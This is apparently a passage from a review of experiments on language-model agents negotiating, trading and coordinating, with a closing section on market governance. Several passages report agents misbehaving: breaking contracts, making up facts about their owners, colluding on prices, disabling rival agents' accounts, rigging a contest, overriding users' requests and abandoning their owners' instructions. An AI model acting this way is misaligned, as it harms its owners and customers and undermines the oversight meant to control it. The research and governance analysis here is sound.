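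Erdogan and colleagues varied what agents knew about each other's values. Besides the comparison with a mediator, they tested ten models bargaining directly or taking part in small auctions. In each auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price, which they could not revise. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, until a bid was below the ask. In a separate test, two agents exchanged units of two goods. The table gives the share of the possible gains that agents achieved when they knew only how the others' values ranked, and when they knew the exact figures.

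| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
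| Two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

In the auctions, exact values led sellers to ask for more above their costs with all ten models, and buyers to bid further below their values with nine. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If each knows this and tries to take most of the gain, the seller may ask 75 while the buyer bids 45, so they do not trade. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the program still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. These pairs could have realised more than 99% of the gains, and failed to do so only because the buyers' bids were below the sellers' asking prices.

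The effect was strongest in auctions where every efficient trade had a wide margin. In these auctions, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with exact values, probably because a wide margin gives both sides more to compete for. A rule that let agents revise their prices might recover some of the lost trades, but the experiment did not include one.

Agents trading two goods can also lose value by exchanging too few units. In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one and achieved half the possible gain. When each knew how the other ranked the goods, they swapped two for two and achieved all of it. When each knew the other's exact values, one agent got two units in return for one. That agent did better than in the two-for-two swap, but the pair achieved only three-quarters of the possible gain.

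As the table shows, exact values helped some models in this setting. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna did poorly with rankings, so they had more room to find better trades. With ten goods instead of two, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models and barely changed those of the other. GPT-5.1, which exact values had hurt in the two-good market, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. More information helps agents find good deals, but it also helps them compete over the gains. The first effect seems to be stronger when good deals are hard to find.

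When agents bargain over the price of a single item, information can change only whether they agree and how they divide the gain. In talks limited to four messages, GPT-5.1 agents agreed 70% of the time when they knew only that a worthwhile price existed. When they knew the exact values, they agreed 93.3% of the time, but the splits were far more unequal. On a Nash product scaled so that an equal split scores 1, their agreements fell from 0.84 (the score of a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (about a 94–6 split). The agent that moved first got most of the benefit, although longer talks reduced its advantage for most models.

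### Shared interests that agents overlook

When agents negotiate over several issues, they can agree easily and still waste a lot of value. The experiment by Li and colleagues had five issues. Two mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could gain by trading concessions. The agents had directly opposed interests on the third, and the fourth mattered little to either. On the fifth, both wanted the same thing and only had to notice it. The agents came from two model families, which the paper does not identify.

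The agents missed the best setting of the shared-interest issue in 76.6% of deals. Those deals were off the Pareto frontier, because changing that one setting would have helped both sides. Li and colleagues compared the agents' deals with packages drawn at random from those that both sides would accept.

| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable packages |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
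| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best setting on the shared-interest issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents lost less value than the random packages, but the other two differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Reaching the frontier is a strict test, because an agreement one step away from the best setting on the shared-interest issue fails it just as a terrible agreement does. With 3,125 possible packages, even a careful pair could easily miss the frontier by a little. The share of value lost better measures how serious the mistakes were. By that measure, these agents did poorly but not disastrously, since they kept almost 80% of the highest possible sum. They could not pay each other, so even some deals on the frontier would have fallen short of that sum.

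Dishonesty explains little of the loss. Agents allowed to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6% of the joint value, compared with 19.5% for agents told to be truthful, and this difference could be due to chance. A more likely cause is that agents assume the other side wants what they want, or fail to work out what it wants. After the talks, they correctly named the other side's top priority only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

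Li and colleagues gave a model the same negotiation transcripts twice, changing only the model's own priorities. It named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% when they were reversed. Since the transcripts were identical, its guesses partly reflected its own priorities. Agents also have to use what they learn, and more accurate guesses alone did not help much. The half of the pairs with the more accurate guesses still lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the other half.

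People, too, often assume that their interests conflict where they agree, so a model can negotiate as well as trained people and still leave value unclaimed. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business-school cases, reports that leading models have reached the level of MBA students.

Liu and colleagues use a less strict test of efficiency, which a deal passes if it comes within 5% of the largest possible surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met this standard in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which wasted the least, left a third of the surplus unclaimed on average.

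Few deals were both efficient and reasonably fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved both in 8.5% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 8.1%, and no model exceeded 8.9%. The fairness test was lenient, since a deal that captured the whole surplus could pass with a split as uneven as 72–28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier more often than GPT-5.4, but many of those deals were lopsided.

Splitting the difference is often a mistake in this market. If each extra month of a lease is worth 20 to the landlord and costs the tenant 5, the pair gains 15 for every month they add. The longest lease allowed is therefore best, and a lower rent can compensate the tenant. Agents that meet halfway on the length give up half the gain available from it. The same is true of the other terms with a continuous range, so a contract full of moderate compromises can waste a large part of the surplus even if it looks sensible.

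Three-quarters of the 160 tasks also involved several buyers or sellers. In those tasks, the best possible surplus is the highest that any pair could reach, so part of the loss may come from dealing with the wrong partner. Before each message, the agents had to estimate the other side's limit and plan a strategy. When Liu and colleagues removed this step for one model, its overall score in one-to-one bargaining fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100. A more elaborate method of simulating the opponent brought only a small further gain. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better, as stronger models did in the supply-chain experiment.

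### Accepting a deal that does harm

An inefficient deal can still leave both sides better off than no deal, but some contracts in the study by Sajja and colleagues did not. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts in every combination and agreed in 159 of 162 cases. In 15.1% of the accepted contracts, an agent was worse off than if it had walked away with its starting money, assuming that both sides kept to the contract where they could.

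The agents had to work out the value of each contract from recipes, changing ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries, rather than read it from a table. Mistakes are easy to make in this calculation. If ingredients for a meal cost 8 and a fifth of them spoil, the real cost is 10, so a supplier that accepts a price of 9 takes a loss. When nothing was uncertain, the contracts were fairly efficient, and some lay on the Pareto frontier. Nearly all the problems occurred in the two environments with high uncertainty.

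The agents could have protected themselves with clauses for bad luck, such as letting the supplier make up a missed delivery the following week, but none of the contracts contained one. When Sajja and colleagues prompted the agents to add such clauses, the agents did so, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil. In up to 31.5% of negotiations, depending on the model and role, agents accepted final terms that were worse for them than a workable offer they had already passed over.

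A simple program did better than the language models. It starts with a high target and lowers it as the deadline approaches, much like the agents that concede step by step. In each round it makes small random changes to the other side's last offer until it finds a contract that meets its current target. It knew no more about the other side's private information than the language models did, but still found contracts that benefited both sides under high uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the program's best contracts across many settings are compared with the models' average results.

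A contract is worth its calculated value only if both sides keep to it. In a separate test, the same models carried out contracts with a program that complied with the terms as long as they did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. Without enforcement, a deal that looks acceptable to the supplier at signing can therefore turn into a loss. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract in 16% to 42% of games. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would meet the other side again, greatly reduced violations but usually also reduced the models' profits.

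A high agreement rate can even be a warning sign. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over a series of projects. A proposal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had a hidden goal of making the talks fail. The table gives the rates of agreement and of invalid agreement, in which an agent voted for a deal worth less to it than no deal.

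| Model | Reasoning step | Agreements | Invalid agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 94.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed most often and accepted the most harmful deals. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of these mistakes. With reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed less often, while DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed often and made almost no invalid deals, so agents can agree often without accepting bad terms.

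An agent can also accept a deal that its user would have refused. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that negotiated the price of an iPhone down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought it, although its user had hoped to spend $500. The agent had apparently compared the offer with the asking price rather than the user's budget. A fixed spending limit enforced outside the model would have prevented the purchase.

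### Agents with the same goal

Language models come much closer to the optimum when they all want the same result. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested seven small open models on a grid task with two to six robots and as many goals. Each robot must reach a different goal, and the team tries to minimise the steps taken until the last robot arrives.

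Every robot has its own copy of the same model and the same map. The robots rank the goals independently and exchange these rankings once. If two of them choose the same goal, each names the robot that should have it, without discussion. If they name the same robot, it gets the goal. Otherwise they try once more, and if they still disagree, the choice is made at random.

The robots needed 13.74 and 13.78 steps on average with the two best models, both versions of Google's Gemma 4. The best possible assignment takes 13.17 steps, so both results were within less than 5% of the optimum. The robots agreed at the first attempt in 96.6% and 99.0% of conflicts. When a simple program sent each robot to its nearest goal, they needed 16.11 steps.

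Much of this success came from the initial rankings. With the smaller Gemma model's rankings unchanged and a fixed rule giving every disputed goal to the lowest-numbered robot, the average was 14.37 steps. Letting the models settle the conflicts saved another 0.63 steps. Although Qwen2.5-VL agreed at the first attempt in 95.9% of conflicts, it ranked the goals badly, which caused more than twice as many conflicts, and it took 15.37 steps. Two Llama models agreed less often and did worse than the simple program.

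The robots had advantages over the bargaining agents. They could see everything that mattered, had no reason to mislead each other, and used identical models, which makes it easier to predict what the others will choose. Like the two TCAS units, they only had to settle on the same good outcome. The experiment does not separate the effect of the shared goal from that of shared information, and coordinating six robots on a grid is a smaller problem than negotiating a long contract. But it shows that even small language models can reach nearly optimal joint decisions when they have the relevant facts and nothing to gain from hiding them.

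## Markets where language-model agents trade for people

In controlled bargaining experiments, researchers tell each agent what every outcome is worth to it. An agent that trades for a person, its owner, has to learn what outcomes are worth to that person, usually from a short conversation, and may get it wrong. A market of such agents can fall short of the best result for their owners in two ways. A *trading loss* occurs when the agents miss good deals that they knew enough to find. An *information loss* occurs when they pursue the wrong deals because they know too little about their owners.

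Suppose that agents trade books for their owners, who then score the books they end up with. The best allocation would score 100 points in total. The best one the agents could find, given what they know about their owners, would score 80, and the one they reach scores 76. The trading loss is 4 points and the information loss is 20, so perfect bargaining would recover only 4 of the 24 points lost.

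In this example, each agent judges trades by what it believes its owner prefers. Every trade may therefore seem acceptable to the agents making it, yet some owners can end up with a book they like less than the one they started with.

### Four runs of the same market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals in Slack, a workplace chat program, without asking the employees to approve anything.

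Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. People carried out only the deals from Run A, but they did not know until the end which run was real or how the runs differed.

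In Run A, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of how much difference it made to have Opus rather than Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
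| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 37.8% |

The median price was $12, so the price differences were about a fifth of a typical sale price. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

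The higher price that the stronger model negotiated only moved $27 of the gain from one colleague to the other, so it did not make the market more or less efficient.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but these averages cover different goods. Judging by the estimates for the same item, the buyer's weaker model accounts for less than half of the gap. These estimates may themselves be somewhat too high, because trades weren't randomly assigned and Opus agents may have been better at spotting good opportunities.

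The extra deals that Opus users completed could have raised the total value, since each trade between willing parties normally creates some gain. But the agents were competing for the same goods, so an extra purchase by one agent may have kept another from buying. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. Run A, in which every agent used Opus, had slightly fewer deals than the average of 199 for the other three, so using the stronger model throughout did not produce an unusual amount of trade.

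### Whether the losing side noticed

Before revealing which run was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rank the results from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

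Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The ratings are consistent with that, but the sample was so small that only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. The survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. People were also ranking whole sets of purchases and sales, and they may have cared more about whether they liked what they got than about a few dollars. Outside an experiment, an owner would see only one result and would be even less likely to notice.

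People's instructions to their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. Some people asked for friendly negotiation, while one wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Buyers who asked for aggressive negotiation did not pay less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and could be due to chance.

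The agents could follow instructions. One man asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout the market. An instruction to be tough probably changes an agent's tone more easily than its judgement about when to hold out.

### What an agent learns from a short chat

One participant in Project Deal found, when he collected the snowboard his agent had bought, that it was identical to one he already owned. The agent had matched his taste very well but had no information about what he had at home. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up details about the life of the person it represented, including a recent house move. Invented facts like these can mislead the other side about what a deal is worth.

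If the owners had been able to approve each deal, the snowboard's buyer could have refused the purchase. Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy such agents with people left out of the process. Approval restores the owner's veto, much as a final vote would with a mediator that sometimes overrules the parties. But a veto can only stop bad trades, and the owner doesn't see the better deals that the agent overlooked.

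Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well agents represent people. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and spent about five minutes chatting with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals with one another. The employees also ranked ten books in order of interest, so Anthropic could assess the agents without relying on the agents' own judgement.

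On average, an agent agreed with its owner about which of two books was better in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs among ten books. An agent that guessed would agree on about 22 or 23. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but it is much closer to guessing than to full agreement.

Suppose two agents swap books because each predicts that its owner will prefer the other book, and each is right 61% of the time, independently of the other. Every swap is acceptable to both agents, but both owners are better off in 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both are worse off in 15%.

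Real trades should turn out better than this. Agents are more likely to be right about two very different books than about two similar ones, so they can avoid many mistakes by swapping only when the difference looks large. The participants had also brought books they wanted to give away, so for many of them almost any other book would have been an improvement.

The 61% match also limits how well an agent can do for its owner, even if it always gets its first choice. Suppose an agent's opinion of each book is its owner's opinion plus random error that follows a bell curve, with just enough error to produce that match. The agent's favourite of ten books would then be, on average, about its owner's fourth favourite. A book picked at random would rank between fifth and sixth on average.

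This fits Anthropic's finding that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. A better model can win more of the books it pursues, but it still has to choose which books to pursue based on a five-minute chat with its owner.

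Agents could learn more about their owners' preferences from what those people have already written. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues had GPT-5 predict what people would like from their past reviews and descriptions of products. On Goodreads book data, collaborative filtering, which learns from the ratings and choices of many users, needed between about 300,000 and 1 million recorded choices to match GPT-5. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The study did not involve trading, but it suggests that giving an agent its owner's old reviews could reduce the information loss.

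Owners may not want to provide more information. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for agents will depend partly on how people weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. Someone who spends five minutes talking to an agent may be content to get their fourth-favourite book, but would find the same error harder to accept when buying a house. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such an agent.

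### Taking the first offer that arrives

Agents can also do badly when the request is clear. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca and has free parking. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. At first, the agent does not know which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the businesses do not know the customer's budget.

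Bansal and colleagues report that all the models they tested strongly preferred the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew.

Accepting the first good offer makes sense if looking further would cost more than the expected gain. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $40 to the customer, and the agent already has one worth $20. Another offer would be better half the time, by $10 on average, so the expected gain is $5. The agent should stop only if getting another offer would cost more than that. Reading another message costs an agent very little, so it should usually keep looking until it has an offer much closer to $40.

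Always taking the first offer also becomes a more serious mistake as the number of offers grows. The first offer is worth $20 on average, however many follow it. The best of three is worth $30 on average, and the best of nine is worth $36. An agent that always takes the first offer gets about 67% of the best offer's average value when there are three offers and 56% when there are nine.

A longer list of search results can also make the agent's own outcome worse. If search returns only restaurants that meet the whole request, an agent that accepts the first reply does little harm. A longer list may include restaurants without the requested parking, and one of these may reply first.

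A search system acts as an overseer in this market by determining which businesses enter an agent's option set, and the order in which their offers arrive affects which one wins. A business that understands the effect of arrival order will spend money on faster replies instead of better food, even though customers gain little from a reply that comes a second sooner.

The experiments use invented restaurants and contractors, and the models date from October 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Still, the preference is large enough to concern market designers, who could reduce it by collecting offers for a short time and showing them together in an order that doesn't depend on how quickly they arrived.

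### Opening proposals as anchors

An opening price can influence a deal even if nobody accepts it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. In the sale of the folding bike, the seller's Opus agent suggested about $75. The buyer's agent, which had already said it could spend up to $100, offered $55. They settled on $65, halfway between the two figures.

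If agents always meet in the middle, each dollar added to the opening price raises the final price by 50 cents, whatever the item is worth to either side. This may explain some of the stronger model's advantage in Project Deal. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) examines negotiations between a buyer and a seller over price and other features. It relates the final price to how much the agents cared about price and to the first price proposed. It concludes that agents negotiate more by anchoring and making small adjustments than by looking for concessions to exchange.

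Agents that had a list of the other side's preferences quickly formed accurate beliefs about them, and even those without one did better than chance. The shortfall therefore came mainly from how the agents traded. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their five-issue negotiations, where pairs with more accurate guesses wasted almost as much value as the others.

Some agents act against their own conclusions. In a conversation published by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent accepted a deal that would have lost it money, although its own explanation recommended rejecting it. The experiment's safeguards stopped the deal. In another conversation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller rejected a final price that would have given it 86% of the gain (3.6, against 0.6 for the buyer), so both got nothing. A simple profit check can block a loss-making deal, but it cannot make an agent accept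 a good offer.

When agents bargain only over a price, an anchor mostly affects how they divide the gain. An anchor can reduce the total gain when they have to decide how much of something to use. This can happen in mobile networks, where operators divide one physical network into *slices* for different kinds of traffic. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a test in which two agents share 60 MHz of radio bandwidth. One manages ordinary mobile broadband and has to keep nearly all delays below 50 milliseconds. The other manages traffic that needs very fast responses, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. Each agent consults a simulation of the network before making a proposal, and they agree once the result is good enough for both.

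Suppose the agents open by proposing 35 and 20 MHz, although 28 and 14 would keep both slices within their limits. The opening proposals are safe and fit within the 60 MHz, and both agents are satisfied with them. If they stop there, the network uses energy on 13 MHz that neither slice needs.

Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, found that agents stuck to their first proposals and reserved far too much capacity. Their remedy is to draw the opening proposals at random from a distribution with fixed limits, so that agents start from different points and have to explore allocations they would otherwise have ignored. The annealing mediator escapes poor drafts in a similar way.

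In the best case, random openings increased the energy saved by 25%. The language model used had only about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in the market experiments, and such a small model may be unusually prone to repeating its first idea. It was fast, though, responding in less than a second on average.

The savings also come from running the network closer to its delay limits. Unused bandwidth is wasteful on a normal day but useful when traffic suddenly rises. An operator would need to set and enforce a fixed minimum of spare capacity, because agents rewarded for saving energy have a reason to use it up.

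### One agent each, or one for everyone

People making a decision as a group could each use a separate agent, or they could give all their requests to one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It tested them in four simulated settings, with tasks that included dividing a shared budget and placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent.

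The separate agents' problems varied with the model and the task. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. These are mostly failures of coordination. A single agent avoids many of them because it sees all the requests and does not have to wait for replies.

An agent that acts for several people also arbitrates between them, which may be acceptable for a lunch order among colleagues. In a market like Project Deal, an agent acting for both buyer and seller would know the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and somebody would have to tell it how to divide the difference.

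Paliskara and colleagues also tried to improve the results with separate agents. When the agents shared a budget, appointing one agent as leader and stating the users' priorities clearly helped. For food orders, the researchers prevented agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more of the failed orders than simply rerunning them.

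## Arbitration when the agents have different owners

Two competing companies are unlikely to hand their bargaining to an agent that one of them controls, and they may have no common authority to turn to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

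| Tier | What the agents have in common | Possible overseer | Possible arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation deploys them all | That organisation | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Their owners accept one agreement and use shared infrastructure | The owners jointly, or a platform operator | An arbitrator named in the agreement, or the operator |
| Open environment | No agreement that binds them all | Voluntary standards groups, for their members only | None that covers all the agents |

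In the federated tier, the agreement covers matters such as liability and disputes, and the infrastructure provides message formats, identity checks and logs. The owners can set up both jointly, or a company such as an online marketplace can make them terms of entry. Reid and colleagues call that company a mediating party, but it acts as an overseer when it sets the terms and as an arbiter when it suspends a trader.

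An "organisation" can be a division or even a team, if it has its own authority. The air traffic centres that negotiated rerouting plans could therefore count as federated, although they all belong to the FAA.

A system can also change tier without its owner noticing. A shop that builds a service agent for human customers controls every agent in the system until a customer sends an agent too. If the shop can rely on that customer to follow its terms of use, the system becomes federated. Otherwise, the shop's agent is in an open environment.

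When agents have different owners, Reid and colleagues advise each owner to treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary. An owner can limit what its own agent spends and how fast it acts, but it has no control over other owners' agents. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

### What the agents' own agreement can miss

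*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report by members of the same team, warns that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that were safe individually were unsafe together.

In one case, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Frequent polling does little harm if only one agent does it. A limit on requests per agent would probably have prevented this, and the system's operator could have set one without knowing what any job was worth.

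Agents built on the same model are prone to such failures because they tend to make the same choices at the same time. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic expects agents with different models and histories to vary more in their behavior, but still less than people would.

An owner cannot protect a shared resource just by telling its own agent to take less, because the other agents can take what it leaves. Only a quota that applies to every agent protects the resource. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language-model agents shared a fishery or a pasture. In most rounds, the agents soon used it up, although a sustainable strategy was available.

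Some behavior benefits every agent in a deal but harms people outside it. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Suppose such sellers raise their price from 11 to 15 and still sell 100 units. Together they gain 400, all of it from their customers. Every seller finds the arrangement acceptable, and it may even be Pareto-efficient if only the sellers count. None of them has a reason to report it, so somebody has to watch the market on the customers' behalf. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms that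 also had no explicit way to communicate.

The case for a central party is stronger when outsiders could be hurt. Two delivery companies might both be willing to fly drones low over a school if neither counts the risk to the people below.

Agents may also fail to agree in time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model, initially unaware of each other, had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours.

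Better bargaining could not have satisfied all three sets of instructions, but a person with authority over the agents could have ended the conflict by choosing a language. An aircraft or a power grid cannot wait four hours, so either someone must have that authority beforehand or the rules must include a default that applies when time runs out.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents set up a contest to decide which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so agents may accept a deal that their owners would not.

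A central party can also improve the options, as the overseer of the air traffic centres did by changing what each centre proposed. It can combine facts held by different agents, too. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

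### Objections to a central party

To pick the best outcome, an arbiter needs to know what each outcome is worth to everyone. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a set of proposals from Google DeepMind, argues that there can easily be too many preferences for any single coordinator to handle. It also cites a traffic control study in which planners that directly controlled most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that was both acceptable to each participant and resilient to competition.

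Preventing the worst outcomes takes much less information. To keep two drones apart, an overseer needs their planned positions, and it can leave the choice among safe routes to their owners. Collusion is harder to police with so little information. Sellers may raise prices at the same time because they are colluding or because their costs have gone up, and an overseer that sees only prices cannot tell which.

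A central service can also fail, and everyone who depends on it then fails at the same time. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an attacker takes over a popular server that supplies tools to agents, and within hours harmful instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. Backups help, and so does a simple rule that each agent can follow alone if the service goes down. The agents must know in advance when that rule takes precedence, or they may face conflicting instructions, as happened at Überlingen.

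Delay is a problem because agents act faster than people can review their decisions. Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. Automated monitors enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. A second automated layer can temporarily freeze accounts or transactions while it gathers evidence. People decide only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

The middle layer greatly reduces the workload for human reviewers. Suppose a market closes 100,000 deals a day and the monitors flag 1% of them. At five minutes per case, people would need 83 hours a day to review every flagged deal. If the middle layer resolves nine cases in ten, they would need about eight. But its mistakes stand unless somebody appeals, so people should also check a sample of the cases it closes.

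Some delay is useful. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before deals become final. In their example, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware and then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel, but it isn't possible when agents must act immediately, as when two aircraft are on a collision course.

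Powerful members may capture the central party, or it may have interests of its own. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale, for example, has little reason to stop sellers from raising prices together. If reputation scores or votes affect decisions, a member can also gain control by creating false identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. Tying each agent to a verified owner would make it easier to detect when one owner runs many agents.

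Capture is harder to rule out when the operator's rules are secret. Reid and colleagues recommend *circuit breakers*, automatic limits or pauses that take effect when, for example, agents draw too heavily on a shared resource. They want the exact triggers hidden so that agents cannot game them. Owners then cannot check whether the operator treats everyone alike, but an independent auditor with access to the triggers could.

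Monitoring also reduces privacy, since rivals have to give the central party data about their agents. Cryptography can limit what they reveal. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a buyer's agent can prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks worked together on fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Even with these methods, an agent can reveal private information through the offers it refuses and the reasons it gives over many rounds.

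An arbiter takes away the owner's veto as well. Owners who agreed to arbitration when they joined a platform have given some consent, and they can limit it to certain kinds of dispute. That consent means less if one platform dominates the market and businesses have little choice but to join.

These replies are more convincing for an arbiter with narrow powers than for one that chooses every outcome. A narrow arbiter can enforce a safety limit or stop a runaway process with fairly little information, and the owners keep most of their freedom.

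### Drone flights without a central planner

Owners can also agree on rules and leave nobody in charge of choosing the outcome. Some drone operators that share airspace do this. Each uses an automated planning service, and the services exchange flight plans under a common standard from ASTM International, a standards organisation. A plan reserves blocks of airspace for particular times. Before a flight, the service goes through four steps:

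- It asks a shared directory which other services have plans in the same area at the same time.
- It gets the details of those plans directly from the other services.
- It looks for a route and time that do not conflict with them.
- It registers its own plan, with proof that it has seen the current version of every plan nearby.

If another service has registered a plan in the meantime, the proof is out of date, so the directory refuses the new plan and the service submitting it has to check again. The directory does not evaluate which plan is better. A new plan normally has to fit around earlier ones of the same priority, but a higher-priority flight, such as one in an emergency, can displace them.

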